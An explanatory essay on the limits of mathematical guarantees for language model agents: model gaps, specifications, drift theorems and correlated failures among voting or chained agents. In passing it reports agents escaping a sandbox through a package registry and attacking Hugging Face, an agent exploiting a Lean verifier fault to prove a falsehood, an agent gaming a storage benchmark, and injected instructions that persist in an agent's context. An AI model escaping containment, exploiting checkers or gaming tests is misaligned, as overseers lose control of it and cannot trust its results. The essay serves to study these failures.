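# What mathematical guarantees about language model agents actually guarantee

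## How a theorem about a model becomes a claim about an agent

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, reads the result and chooses again. Companies use these agents to write software, answer customers and move money, and some people who have to rely on them want more assurance than good test results. Some researchers therefore offer mathematical guarantees. A theorem may bound the chance that an agent fails at a task, or prove that a forbidden payment can never go through.

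Any theorem of this kind is about a mathematical model, which is a simplified description of the system a company deploys. That system includes the agent and its tools, software, users and surroundings. The mathematical model may be a random process, a set of independent trials, or a world model, which describes how the surroundings respond to actions. The model gap is the difference between the mathematical model and the system. The theorem's premises are the conditions it assumes, and its specification is the formal statement of what counts as safe or correct.

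### Three links between a proof and a safety claim

Suppose a shop deploys an agent that handles refunds, and an engineer proves that the agent can never pay out more than €5,000 in a day. The shop can rely on this only if the proof is valid, the mathematical model fits the system, and the specification matches what the shop wants. If each request produces exactly one transfer in the model, but the real payment service sometimes repeats a transfer after a timeout, the shop can lose more than €5,000 in a day even though the proof is valid. And if the shop wanted to stop paying fraudulent claims, a daily cap is the wrong specification, because it limits only the total paid.

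Only the validity of the proof is a mathematical question. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, can settle it mechanically. Someone has to examine the payment service to find out whether it repeats transfers, and the shop has to decide whether a cap was the right thing to ask for.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, divide the failures of agent-written software along the same lines. In one case, an agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's program raised throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test, but because the benchmark used predictable values, it regenerated them on demand instead of storing them. The specification omitted the requirement that a store keep whatever its clients put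 into it. There was also a fault in the model, since real clients don't send predictable values. A formal proof can guarantee that a program meets its written requirements in every case the model admits, but that guarantee doesn't cover either of these faults. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that such gaps are closed.

The distinction has become urgent because formal proofs now take much less work to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that an Anthropic project produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days, whereas the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years. Checking a proof's premises has not become easier in the same way. *ProofStudio* (2026) describes Claude's machine-checked proofs that 239 entry points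 in 123 software libraries cannot crash. These proofs hold under stated execution assumptions and input bounds, and someone still has to compare those with the computers on which the libraries run.

### What a proof of correctness compares

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

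Smith's reason is that a proof of correctness compares two descriptions, both written in terms of the same model of the world. The program describes how to do the job step by step, and the specification describes the result. The proof establishes that anything that obeys the program satisfies the specification. If the model has no moon in it, the program and specification can agree and the station will still raise the alarm. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

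Smith also gave a small example of how a specification can miss what its writer wants. The specification calls for a program that takes a number C and returns A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 meets the specification and can be proved correct, even though the person who wrote the specification was hoping for 2 and 7. If the specification is changed to rule out 1, the program could still return −1 and −14. Smith doubted that anyone could list every such exclusion for an ordinary object. For example, a refrigerator could meet a buyer's specifications for temperature, power and price and still fling projectiles when the door opens.

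Smith held that there was no theory of the relation between model and world. Model theory, a branch of logic, covers only the relation between descriptions and models. Simulation does not fill this gap, because a simulation runs on the same model.

Smith's limit on verification, programs of a few hundred lines, is out of date, because engineers have since verified an entire operating-system kernel. But his argument about models never depended on size. It also leaves room for evidence. Smith thought that attempting a proof forces designers to make their model explicit, and that people have reason to trust a program after it has worked for a long time in actual use. That kind of trust is hard to establish when even one failure is unacceptable, which was his worry about missile defence.

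### Requirements about the world

Ten years later, Jackson and Zave (1995), two researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to write down part of the missing relation. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* separates a requirement, which concerns the world, from a specification, which in their narrower use of the word concerns only what a machine does at its interface with the world. Properties of the environment, which hold whatever the machine does, connect the two. The requirement has to follow from the specification and these properties together.

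Their example is a turnstile at a zoo, where entries must never outnumber payments. The controlling software receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It receives no signal when someone enters, so a programmer can't implement the rule about entries directly. Facts about the turnstile connect that rule to what the software can detect and control. Every entry follows a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. So the software has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after a push that uses up the last coin.

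Suppose the damper wears out, so that visitors can get through in 300 milliseconds. The software still locks the barrier within 760 milliseconds and the derivation is still valid, but a visitor can now get in without paying.

This partly answers Smith's complaint. The 750 milliseconds is an explicit premise, so anyone with a stopwatch can test it. In the refund case, "one request produces one transfer" would be the same kind of premise. Part of the argument is still informal, because Jackson and Zave tie each formal term to the world with a description in ordinary language (what counts as a push, what counts as a valid coin), and no derivation covers those descriptions.

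### Where risk remains after a safety proof

In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left a sandbox (an isolated test environment) through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had proved the sandbox safe. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) identify four places where risk would have remained even with such a proof.

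Relying on a formal proof means trusting the verifier, the program that checks the proof, which may accept something that is not a proof. Lean's developers repaired a fault of this kind in version 4.32.1 and three more in version 4.34.0, and an OpenAI agent had used one of those to produce two separate derivations of a falsehood. It also means trusting the logical theory in which the proof is written, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

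The definitions matter too, because a proof that the sandbox meets a formal condition is worth little if the condition does not amount to "no escape". The same problem occurs in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. According to the same post, about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that all the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it.

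The fourth place is what Kang and Kim call the schema, the assignment of formal symbols to parts of the deployed system. The people who tested the sandbox treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but it could also send requests to other servers. A valid proof about the sandbox as they pictured it would not have prevented the agents' escape.

A fault in the verifier or the theory makes the proof unreliable, poor definitions make the specification poor, and a schema that doesn't match the deployed system is a model gap. Some of these problems take much more work to address than others. A second, independent checker can check the same proof. Every proof in a theory relies on the same assumption that the theory is consistent, and logicians have studied consistency for a century. Careful definitions can be reused in many proofs. The schema, however, has to be compared with each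 deployed system separately, and attackers also look for mismatches between the two.

### A refund agent with a 1% chance of error

Guarantees about probabilities bring in premises of their own. Let the refund agent need 20 steps for each refund (read the request, find the order, check the policy and so on), with a 1% chance of error at each. The chance of a refund without any error is then

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

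so about 18 refunds in 100 contain a mistake.

The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that one event's occurrence does not change the probability of another. Strictly, it needs only that each step has a 99% chance of being clean given that all earlier steps were clean, because the product of those conditional chances always equals the chance of 20 clean steps. Without this condition, a 1% error rate at each step means the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99. It is 0.80 if no two errors ever fall on the same refund, and 0.99 if errors at all 20 steps always fall on the same refunds.

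The calculation also assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities do not change over time. Step 20 has to be as reliable as step 1, and next month's steps as reliable as last month's. If a software update raises the error rate to 3%, the success rate drops to 0.97²⁰, about 0.54. Statisticians often call the two assumptions together "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every trial is drawn separately from the same distribution. Using the 1% figure usually depends on this premise too, because somebody estimated it by counting errors in past steps and is now applying it to new ones.

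Another common premise is the Markov property, under which the next state depends only on the current state. The refund calculation is a simple Markov process with two states, "no error so far" and "error". At each step, the process moves from the first to the second with probability 1%. A further premise is that it never moves back, so an agent that notices a wrong order number and corrects it will do better than the calculated 0.82. A language model agent also reads the record of its earlier steps before choosing the next one, so two states may be far too few for the Markov property to hold.

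Two premises have nothing to do with probability theory: that every refund takes exactly 20 steps, and that the person who counted the errors used the shop's definition of "error".

### All behaviours, or a probability

The €5,000 cap is a different sort of guarantee. A gate between the agent and the payment service could keep a running total and refuse any payment that would push the total over the limit. The total starts the day at zero and no permitted payment can take it past €5,000, so by induction it stays within the limit after any number of payments. This proof covers every sequence of requests, including those from an agent that is malfunctioning badly or following a fraudster's instructions. Tests could not cover them all, since each test covers only one sequence.

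Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply this principle to agents' tool access. Before a call runs, the agent must supply a proof that the call preserves the agreed limits "in every case allowed by its model". Their guarantee depends on premises about the proof checker, the software around the agent and the descriptions of the tools. It assumes nothing about the agent, and does not require independence or stationarity. However, a single way to bypass the proof check, or a single wrong description of a tool, can defeat the guarantee.

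The meaning of a probability depends on what it ranges over. The figure of 0.82 might describe repeated attempts at one refund, where only the language model's output is random, or it might describe refunds drawn from last month's requests. These two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose 90% of refunds are simple, with an error rate of 0.2% per step, and 10% are hard, with a rate of 8.2%, so the average is still 1%. Suppose also that the steps are conditionally independent, meaning independent once we fix whether the refund is simple or hard. The success rate is then 0.96 on simple refunds, 0.18 on hard ones and 0.88 over the mixture.

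A proof checker cannot determine which mixture of requests the agent will meet. As Kang and Kim put it, the world fixes the true probability, not the definitions, so a derivation that treats i.i.d. data as an axiom has assumed what it needed to establish. Their standard is severe because they demand certainty, whereas a statistician would accept the i.i.d. premise after checking the data for trends and clusters. But those checks cover only the requests that have already come in. Customers who discover which refund requests confuse the agent can send more of them, and for those requests the relevant figure is 0.18.

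## Theorems that bound how far an agent's behaviour drifts

In the refund calculation, the agent had the same chance of error at every step, which may not be true in a long session. An assistant that should be formal can become chatty after thirty messages, and one that should attach a risk warning to all investment advice may start leaving it out. Researchers call this gradual departure from instructions drift, and some have proved upper bounds on it.

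Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, models drift as a random quantity that a monitoring program repeatedly reduces. A developer writes a contract, a list of constraints on the agent. The agent must never break a hard constraint, such as keeping personal data private. It may break a soft one, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers within a few steps. The program checks the constraints after every turn and prompts the agent to correct itself when a soft one fails. The theorem gives the long-run average and spread of the drift under this enforcement, and bounds the probability that the drift is far above its average.

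### Computing the drift score

The drift score D has two parts. The compliance part is the share of constraints, by weight, that the agent is currently breaking. The other part compares the agent's recent mix of actions with its mix in a reference session where it behaved well. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. With the default weights that Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) give in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the sequel,

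D = 0.6 × (share of constraints broken) + 0.4 × (divergence of actions).

Suppose the refund agent has ten equally weighted constraints and is breaking two. In the reference session, 80% of its actions were order look-ups and 20% were messages to customers. Now each makes up half. The divergence between the two distributions is about 0.07, so D is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.07, or about 0.15.

A limit on D is only as useful as D itself. With equal weights, leaking a customer's bank details adds the same 0.06 to D as an unprofessional tone. A developer can give the leak more weight, but a low average still doesn't rule out a leak. An agent that breaks all its constraints while keeping its usual mix of actions has a D of only 0.6.

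### From the equation to the tail bound

The theorem concerns a D that obeys the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

In a short time dt, drift rises by α dt on its own, enforcement removes γD dt, and random noise adds σ dW, where dW is a Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance dt. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which physicists also use to model a particle on a spring jostled by molecules.

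The long-run average follows from the first two terms, because the noise averages out. While the average is below α/γ it rises, and while it is above α/γ it falls, so it settles at α/γ. To find the spread, Bhardwaj follows the squared distance between D and this level. Enforcement shrinks the average squared distance at rate 2γ, and the noise adds σ² per unit of time. The two effects balance when the variance is σ²/(2γ). The long-run distribution is Gaussian, and a standard inequality for Gaussian tails then gives, for any margin η above zero,

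P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²).

With α = 0.05, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.1 and time measured in turns, D has mean 0.2 and variance 0.02, so its standard deviation is about 0.14. For the chance that D exceeds 0.5, the margin η is 0.3 and the bound is exp(−2.25), about 0.105. The exact Gaussian probability is about 0.017, so the bound holds but is about six times too high.

Suppose the monitor is half as effective as the developer thought, so γ is 0.125. The mean doubles to 0.4 and the standard deviation rises to 0.2. A drift of 0.5 is now half a standard deviation above the mean, and the exact probability of exceeding it rises from 1 in 60 to nearly 1 in 3 (about 0.31).

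A developer can also solve the bound for γ. Keeping the chance of exceeding 0.5 to 1% or less, with α and σ as before, takes a γ of about 0.36. (The paper also prints a simplified rule for small noise. It agrees with the exact one only if the tolerated drift happens to be twice α, so it is safer to solve the full quadratic.)

All these probabilities refer to one moment in a long session. The 0.017 means that drift is above 0.5 about 1.7% of the time, not that 98.3% of sessions stay below 0.5 throughout. A process of this kind eventually exceeds any level, and in a session of several hundred turns, drift will probably exceed 0.5 at least once.

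### An expected drift below 1

Both papers point out that, by the theorem, expected drift is below 1 if the recovery rate γ is greater than the natural drift rate α. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this the design criterion for a contract.

But D lies between 0 and 1 by definition, so its average can't exceed 1 whatever the agent does. "Expected drift below 1" is therefore a vacuous bound, meaning that it excludes almost nothing. For example, a contract with α = 0.24 and γ = 0.25 meets the criterion, but its predicted average drift is 0.96, close to the worst possible score.

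The criterion seems informative only because the D in the equation, unlike the real score, can take any value. In the example with a mean of 0.2, the Gaussian distribution gives D about an 8% chance of being negative. Bhardwaj calls the restriction to non-negative drift a modelling simplification and argues that it does little harm when the spread is small compared with the mean. That may be reasonable, but checking whether the spread is small enough requires measuring it.

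### The premises in the equation

The equation assumes that enforcement pulls the agent back in proportion to its drift, so the pull must be twice as strong at a drift of 0.4 as at 0.2. A corrective prompt might do that, but it might also work well on small lapses and fail once the conversation is full of bad examples for the model to imitate.

The coefficients α, γ and σ are constants, which is a form of stationarity. The natural drift rate α is therefore the same at turn 200 as at turn 2, even though the agent has read a far longer record by then. Bhardwaj lists the dilution of instructions in a long context as one cause of natural drift, which is a reason to expect α to grow as the record gets longer.

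In the mathematical model, the noise is Gaussian and arrives in many small, independent amounts, but the score D jumps by 0.06 at once when the refund agent breaks one of its ten constraints. The divergence part of D uses a sliding window of recent actions, so consecutive scores share most of their data and their errors are correlated. The window also puts the Markov property in doubt, because the next score depends on which actions are about to leave the window as well as on the current score.

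### Twelve turns of evidence

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions in which language models gave financial advice, and reports that contracts kept drift below 0.27 in extended sessions. That figure comes from a test of four models in 12-turn sessions, with 120 sessions under contract and 120 without. The highest value was 0.264, for Mistral Large 3. This value appears to be the peak of an average over sessions, so single sessions may have gone higher. With the default weights and an unchanged mix of actions, a score of 0.264 would mean the agent was breaking 44% of its constraints by weight.

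The shape of the curves is a bigger problem for the theorem. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth, and all four language models showed the same pattern of early stability and later increase. Under the equation, average drift changes quickly at first and then levels off, so if it had settled at 0.083 by turn eight, it should have stayed there. Bhardwaj attributes the rise to accumulating soft violations and still regards the curves as confirming the theorem, with fits that explain 49% to 75% of the variation (R²). But the equation's coefficients are constant, so it cannot represent violations that accumulate and speed up the drift. The data are therefore evidence against this process, though they may fit some other bounded one.

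The experiments also don't show that enforcement limits drift. The sessions without contracts produced no drift score, because the software computes it only under a contract. In a related test with six-turn sessions, Bhardwaj replayed the uncontracted sessions through the same evaluator, which found at most 0.3 soft violations per session, against five to seven in the sessions with contracts. He explains that violations are invisible without monitoring. But the replay applied the constraints after the fact and should have exposed them too, so either the two counts are not comparable or the agents under contract behaved worse.

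The long-run mean also gives only the ratio α/γ. In the 12-turn test, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from every soft violation and had an average drift of 0.180, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered from half of its own and averaged 0.069. This is consistent with the theorem if Claude's natural drift rate was much higher, but confirming that would require measuring the rate separately. The sequel restates the theorem, but its experiments concern agents that fail together, and none estimates α, γ or σ.

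### The same argument in turns

Agents act in turns, and a simpler argument suits them better. Let error(t) be the distance between the agent's behaviour and some desired level at turn t. Suppose each turn multiplies the old error by at most λ, a number below 1, and adds at most ε:

error(t+1) ≤ λ·error(t) + ε.

Applying this twice gives error(2) ≤ λ²·error(0) + λε + ε. After t turns,

error(t) ≤ λᵗ·error(0) + ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹).

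The first term shrinks to zero, and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − λ). The error therefore settles at or below ε/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.25. With λ = 0.95 it is 1, which places no restriction on a score that cannot exceed 1. With λ = 1 there is no bound, because the error can grow by 0.05 every turn.

A contraction is a step that shrinks errors by a fixed factor. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process contains one, because each turn multiplies the expected distance from the mean by e^(−γ), which is 0.78 when γ is 0.25. But the recursion requires only an inequality that holds at every turn, without requiring Gaussian noise or constant coefficients, and its conclusion applies to every session rather than to an average.

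The drawback is that ε has to cover the worst turn. If the agent reads a misleading web page once in a thousand turns and its error jumps by 0.3, then ε is at least 0.3 and the ceiling with λ = 0.8 rises to at least 1.5. Control engineers would call ε a bound on the disturbance. For a language model, it is hard to find a bound that is both true and small.

### Four ways of treating the premise

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a language model's word probabilities depart from those of GPT-4.1, which serves as the reference for behaviour consistent with the user's goal. It proposes a version of the recursion in which reminders of the goal subtract from the error, and calls the resulting bound "illustrative rather than universal". The bound is (ε − δ)/(1 − λ), where δ is the average strength of the reminders. The caution is justified because the bound is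 negative when the reminders are stronger than the noise (δ > ε), which is the case the paper recommends, and a distance cannot be negative.

They also looked for the pull towards a stable level in their data. For each language model, they plotted the change in divergence from one turn to the next against the current divergence and fitted a line. The slope was always negative, which they interpret as a restoring force. Yet four of the six slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25, and pure noise around a fixed average produces a slope of −1, because an unusually high value is probably followed by a lower one. Their rewriting task lasted eight turns, which gives seven changes per conversation, and even a random walk, with no pull towards any level, tends to produce a negative slope in such a short series. The steepest slope was −2.44, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders. Taken literally, this means that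 each turn multiplies the deviation by −1.44, so deviations grow, contrary to the premise that λ is below 1.

The experiments support two more modest findings, neither of which depends on the theorem. Divergence did not grow uncontrollably over these short conversations. In simulated shopping and airline conversations, restating the goal twice lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in three language models.

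The premise is easier to test in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies teams of agents that write lessons from their mistakes, some helpful and some wrong, into a shared memory. Its recursion describes the expected error after each new lesson, given everything that has happened so far, so a rare bad turn matters only in proportion to its probability. The paper proves an upper bound on the expected error and, under a further condition, a lower bound that stays above zero if bad lessons keep entering the memory. It notes that the condition for the lower bound can be tested by regressing the next error on the current one.

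Such a regression could refute the condition but not establish it, because the theorem requires the inequality to hold in every state the team can reach, and a regression line describes an average over the states the team did reach. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they validated their drift parameters only on observed trajectories. Their best test used a different version of the system, which accepts a lesson only if an external check shows that the lesson reduces the error. They estimated the parameters from three runs and used them, without refitting, to predict the error in two others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the results and were typically off by 0.032. This is good evidence that the parameters can predict the error in new runs of the same task, but not that they can do so for a different task.

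A third treatment includes the mismatch between the system and its mathematical model in the theorem, and limits how far the two can differ, at least for one quantity. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repeatedly exchange numerical estimates. In the mathematical model, each agent's next estimate is a weighted average of its own starting estimate and what it hears from others. A real language model won't follow this formula exactly, and its departure from the formula at each turn is the residual, which the researchers calculate from the conversation log. If no residual exceeds δ, the real estimates stay within δ/(1 − λ) of the predicted ones, where λ is the largest weight that any agent gives to the others.

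Liu and colleagues report that the bound held in all 254 test conditions. This follows by arithmetic, because they took δ to be the largest residual in the same run and fitted λ to the data. The formula also accounted for 74% of the variation in the groups' real estimates, which is more informative. Liu and colleagues call the premise falsifiable because every residual is in the log. It is falsifiable if someone fixes δ in advance, but after a finite run some δ is always large enough to satisfy it. They also say that the bound is vacuous in their discussion benchmarks, where agents put no weight on their starting estimates and λ is 1.

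*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) studies unwanted content that enters an agent's context and continues to influence it. The appendix describes what would follow if a similar condition held, with the agent's expected distance from a contaminated state shrinking at each turn, apart from some noise. Wang labels this passage "not a theorem". Nobody can check the condition for a deployed language model system, because nobody has access to the system's true state or to the probabilities that govern its changes.

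This example also shows that a pull towards a stable level is not always desirable, because here the stable level is the contaminated one. In Wang's measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, injected preferences and instructions still affected the answers in 10 of 10 runs ten turns after the content entered, while the number of runs showing an injected sign-off style fell from 9 to 1. These results suggest that a single recovery rate γ cannot describe every kind of deviation, but they don't refute a theorem about agents under contract, because Wang's agent had no monitor to correct it.

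### Data that would refute a drift model

Suppose the shop's engineers fit α, γ and σ to half of their recorded sessions and get the values in the example above (0.05, 0.25 and 0.1). They can then test the equation's predictions on the other half. Average drift should level off at 0.2, and a curve that steepens late in the session would refute the equation. The variance should be 0.02. The correlation between two drift scores should be 0.78 when they are one turn apart, 0.37 at four turns and 0.08 at ten. If the correlations and the average curve give different values of γ, at least one premise is false.

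Experiments can test the pull more directly. The engineers could raise the agent's drift by 0.2 in some sessions and by 0.4 in others, for example by inserting badly written replies into the record. If the pull is linear, both disturbances should halve in just under three turns. If the smaller one fades and the larger one stays, the pull isn't linear, and the theorem fails for the larger disturbances, where the shop needs it most. The engineers could also switch off the corrections and keep computing the score, which Bhardwaj's comparison did not do. Drift should then climb by about 0.05 per turn at first. If it doesn't, something other than the monitor was keeping it low.

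Test sessions have to be as long as real ones. If the level around which drift fluctuates rises by 0.001 per turn, it gains only 0.012 in 12 turns, which nobody would notice among the noise, but 0.5 in 500 turns.

The recursion is easier to refute, provided its author fixes λ and ε before the run. It is false if the error in any one turn exceeds λ times the previous error plus ε.

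## Multiplying reliabilities and counting votes: the independence premise

Drift is a problem for a single agent, but many systems contain several. Engineers commonly use one of two rules to work out how reliable the agents are together. The product rule is for a chain, in which every agent has to succeed. It multiplies the agents' success rates, just as the earlier refund calculation multiplied those of 20 steps. For m agents with success rates r₁ to rₘ,

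P(all succeed) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ.

The majority rule is for redundant agents, which all do the same task and vote on the answer. If each of n agents errs with probability q, and n is odd, the chance that more than half of them err is the sum of

C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k agents that err. For five agents with an error rate of 5%, the sum is 0.116%. For thirteen it is about one in a million. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use this rule to argue that cheap language models can meet the manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million.

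Both rules assume that the agents' errors are independent. Agents that run on the same language model usually make correlated errors, so a chain is more reliable than the product implies and a vote is less reliable than the sum implies.

### Random seeds and hard tasks

Patel and colleagues explicitly assume that errors are independent across calls to a language model with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random selection of words, so two calls with different seeds can give different answers to the same question. The researchers also vary the temperature, which controls how random the selection is.

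Different seeds do give independence once the task is fixed. If someone puts the same question to a language model in two separate sessions, the first answer cannot affect the second. But the majority rule uses one error rate for all tasks, and some tasks are harder than others. Let q now be the chance of error on a particular task. Two runs both err on that task with probability q², and over all tasks the chance that both err is

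average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The independence calculation includes only the first term, so it is correct only if the variance is zero, meaning all tasks are equally hard.

In the earlier mixture of refund requests, the agent failed on 4% of simple requests and 82% of hard ones, or 11.7% overall. If two runs failed independently, both would fail on 1.4% of requests (11.7% squared), but both actually fail on 6.9%. If five runs vote on whether to pay, all the wrong runs give the same answer. Assuming independence, the majority would be wrong on 1.3% of requests, but the real rate is 9.6%. On hard requests, voting raises the error rate from 82% to 96%.

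Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. For a fixed question, the errors of separate runs were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03). Across questions, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, because both runs shared the model's typical error on each question.

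A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into the number of independent runs that N actual runs are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Thirty runs of one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent runs, and adding more cannot raise this above 1/ρ, or about 1.10, where ρ is the correlation between runs. Thirty runs from different models, with a correlation of 0.591, are equivalent to 1.65 independent runs. Using a team of thirty instead of a single agent reduced error by a median of 1.7%. If the runs had not shared an error on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but did not change the shared error, so the agents agreed more without becoming more accurate.

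These were fairly small models, and the value of 0.906 would be lower on questions where a model's typical errors were more alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič can't say why the errors are shared. Similar training text is one possible cause. Another is wrong official answers, which they flagged as possible for 5.5% of the questions.

Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. They report a correlation of 0.42 between runs, which fell to 0.18 when they varied the temperature and to about 0.08 when they used models from different families. Their formula supposes that the agents err as one with probability ρ and independently otherwise. The system's error rate is then

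(1 − ρ) × (the majority rule's result) + ρq.

From this they conclude that eleven agents, each with a 5% error rate, could meet the standard of 3.4 defects per million even if their errors had a correlation of 0.99. This appears to be an algebraic slip. At a correlation of 0.08, the last term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 defects per million. Eleven agents would miss the standard even with no correlation, and thirteen would meet it only with a correlation of about 0.00005 or less.

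The formula also does not hold for every pattern of shared errors with the same ρ. For three agents with a 5% error rate each and an error correlation of 0.08, it gives a 1.1% chance of a wrong majority. If shared errors always affect exactly two of the three agents, the chance is 1.9%.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system votes on the results. The method relies on the teams making unrelated mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

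Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Voting could still improve on a single program, but nobody could calculate the improvement by multiplying failure rates.

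### Two agents on 18,000 missions

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a comparable test on language model agents. Bhardwaj's first paper on agent contracts had multiplied reliabilities along a chain, assuming that once the handover between two agents is in order, the second agent's success does not depend on the first's. For the sequel, the researchers preregistered the test, fixing the hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis before collecting any results. They then ran 18,000 missions, 6,000 in each of three conditions, in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had kept its contract, so the scores did not depend on a language model's judgement.

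In one condition, both agents ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The first agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Co-failure, meaning two components failing on the same task, occurred on 2,177 (90%) of the 2,418 missions where at least one agent failed.

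Part of this co-failure may come from the handover, because an agent that receives bad work is likely to produce bad work. But in two smaller experiments, where the agents received each mission separately and never saw each other's output, co-failure was still far above the level expected if failures were independent. When two workers both ran Mistral Small, both failed on about 83% of the missions that at least one of them failed.

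Few companies would deploy agents that fail on nearly 40% of their missions, so it matters whether better agents behave the same way. A further experiment used Grok 4.5 as the first agent, and the two agents' failure rates were 1.7% and 5.9%. Both agents failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, when about 2 would be expected if their failures were independent. But the agents again worked in a chain, so bad handovers could account for much of the excess.

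### Opposite effects on chains and checks

A chain succeeds more often when its agents tend to fail on the same missions. Independent agents with the failure rates of the two Mistral agents would both have succeeded on 38.1% of missions, but the real ones did so on 59.7%. This excess of about 22 percentage points equals the excess of joint failures, because when two failures fall on one mission instead of two, one more mission has no failure. So for given failure rates, dependence adds the same amount, the covariance of the two outcomes, to the chance that both agents fail and to the chance that both succeed.

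Suppose the shop's refund agent and a second agent are each wrong in 5% of cases, and both are wrong in 90% of the cases where at least one is. Both are then wrong in 4.7% of all cases, while multiplying their error rates gives 0.25%. If the shop needs both agents to be right, it does better than the product rule predicts, because both are right in 94.7% of cases instead of 90.3%. But if the second agent is a reviewer meant to catch the first one's mistakes, a mistake gets past both of them 19 times as often as predicted.

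The preregistered experiment used a chain, where multiplying reliabilities underestimates the reliability of the whole. The preregistration described the product rule as "anti-conservative" in this case, but a proposition in the same paper shows the opposite. The paper's warning about overstated reliability applies instead to reviewers, backup agents and votes.

### Changing the model, changing the vendor

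In the other two conditions, Mistral Small was still the first agent, but the second was either a smaller model from the same vendor or a model from Google. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio is 1 for independent agents.

| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | Share of failed missions on which both fail | Odds ratio |
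|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 74% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (other vendor) | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79% | 107 |

Using a different model clearly reduced the dependence, but most of it remained. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. Measured by the odds ratio, the gap between the two vendors is within the statistical error. The share of failed missions on which both models fail is higher for Gemma than for Ministral, but this doesn't show that changing vendor does harm. Ministral is a weaker model and failed alone on 757 missions, against 225 for Gemma, and those extra failures lower its share. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in failure rates.

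Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that dependence would fall at both steps, and they report that the prediction failed at the vendor step. They disclose that they decided to emphasise the odds ratio only after seeing the data. The measure they had registered also fell significantly between the same-model condition and the other-vendor condition. More seriously, each replacement differed from Mistral Small in both ability and training, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also used only one replacement model per condition, which gives little basis for a general rule about vendors.

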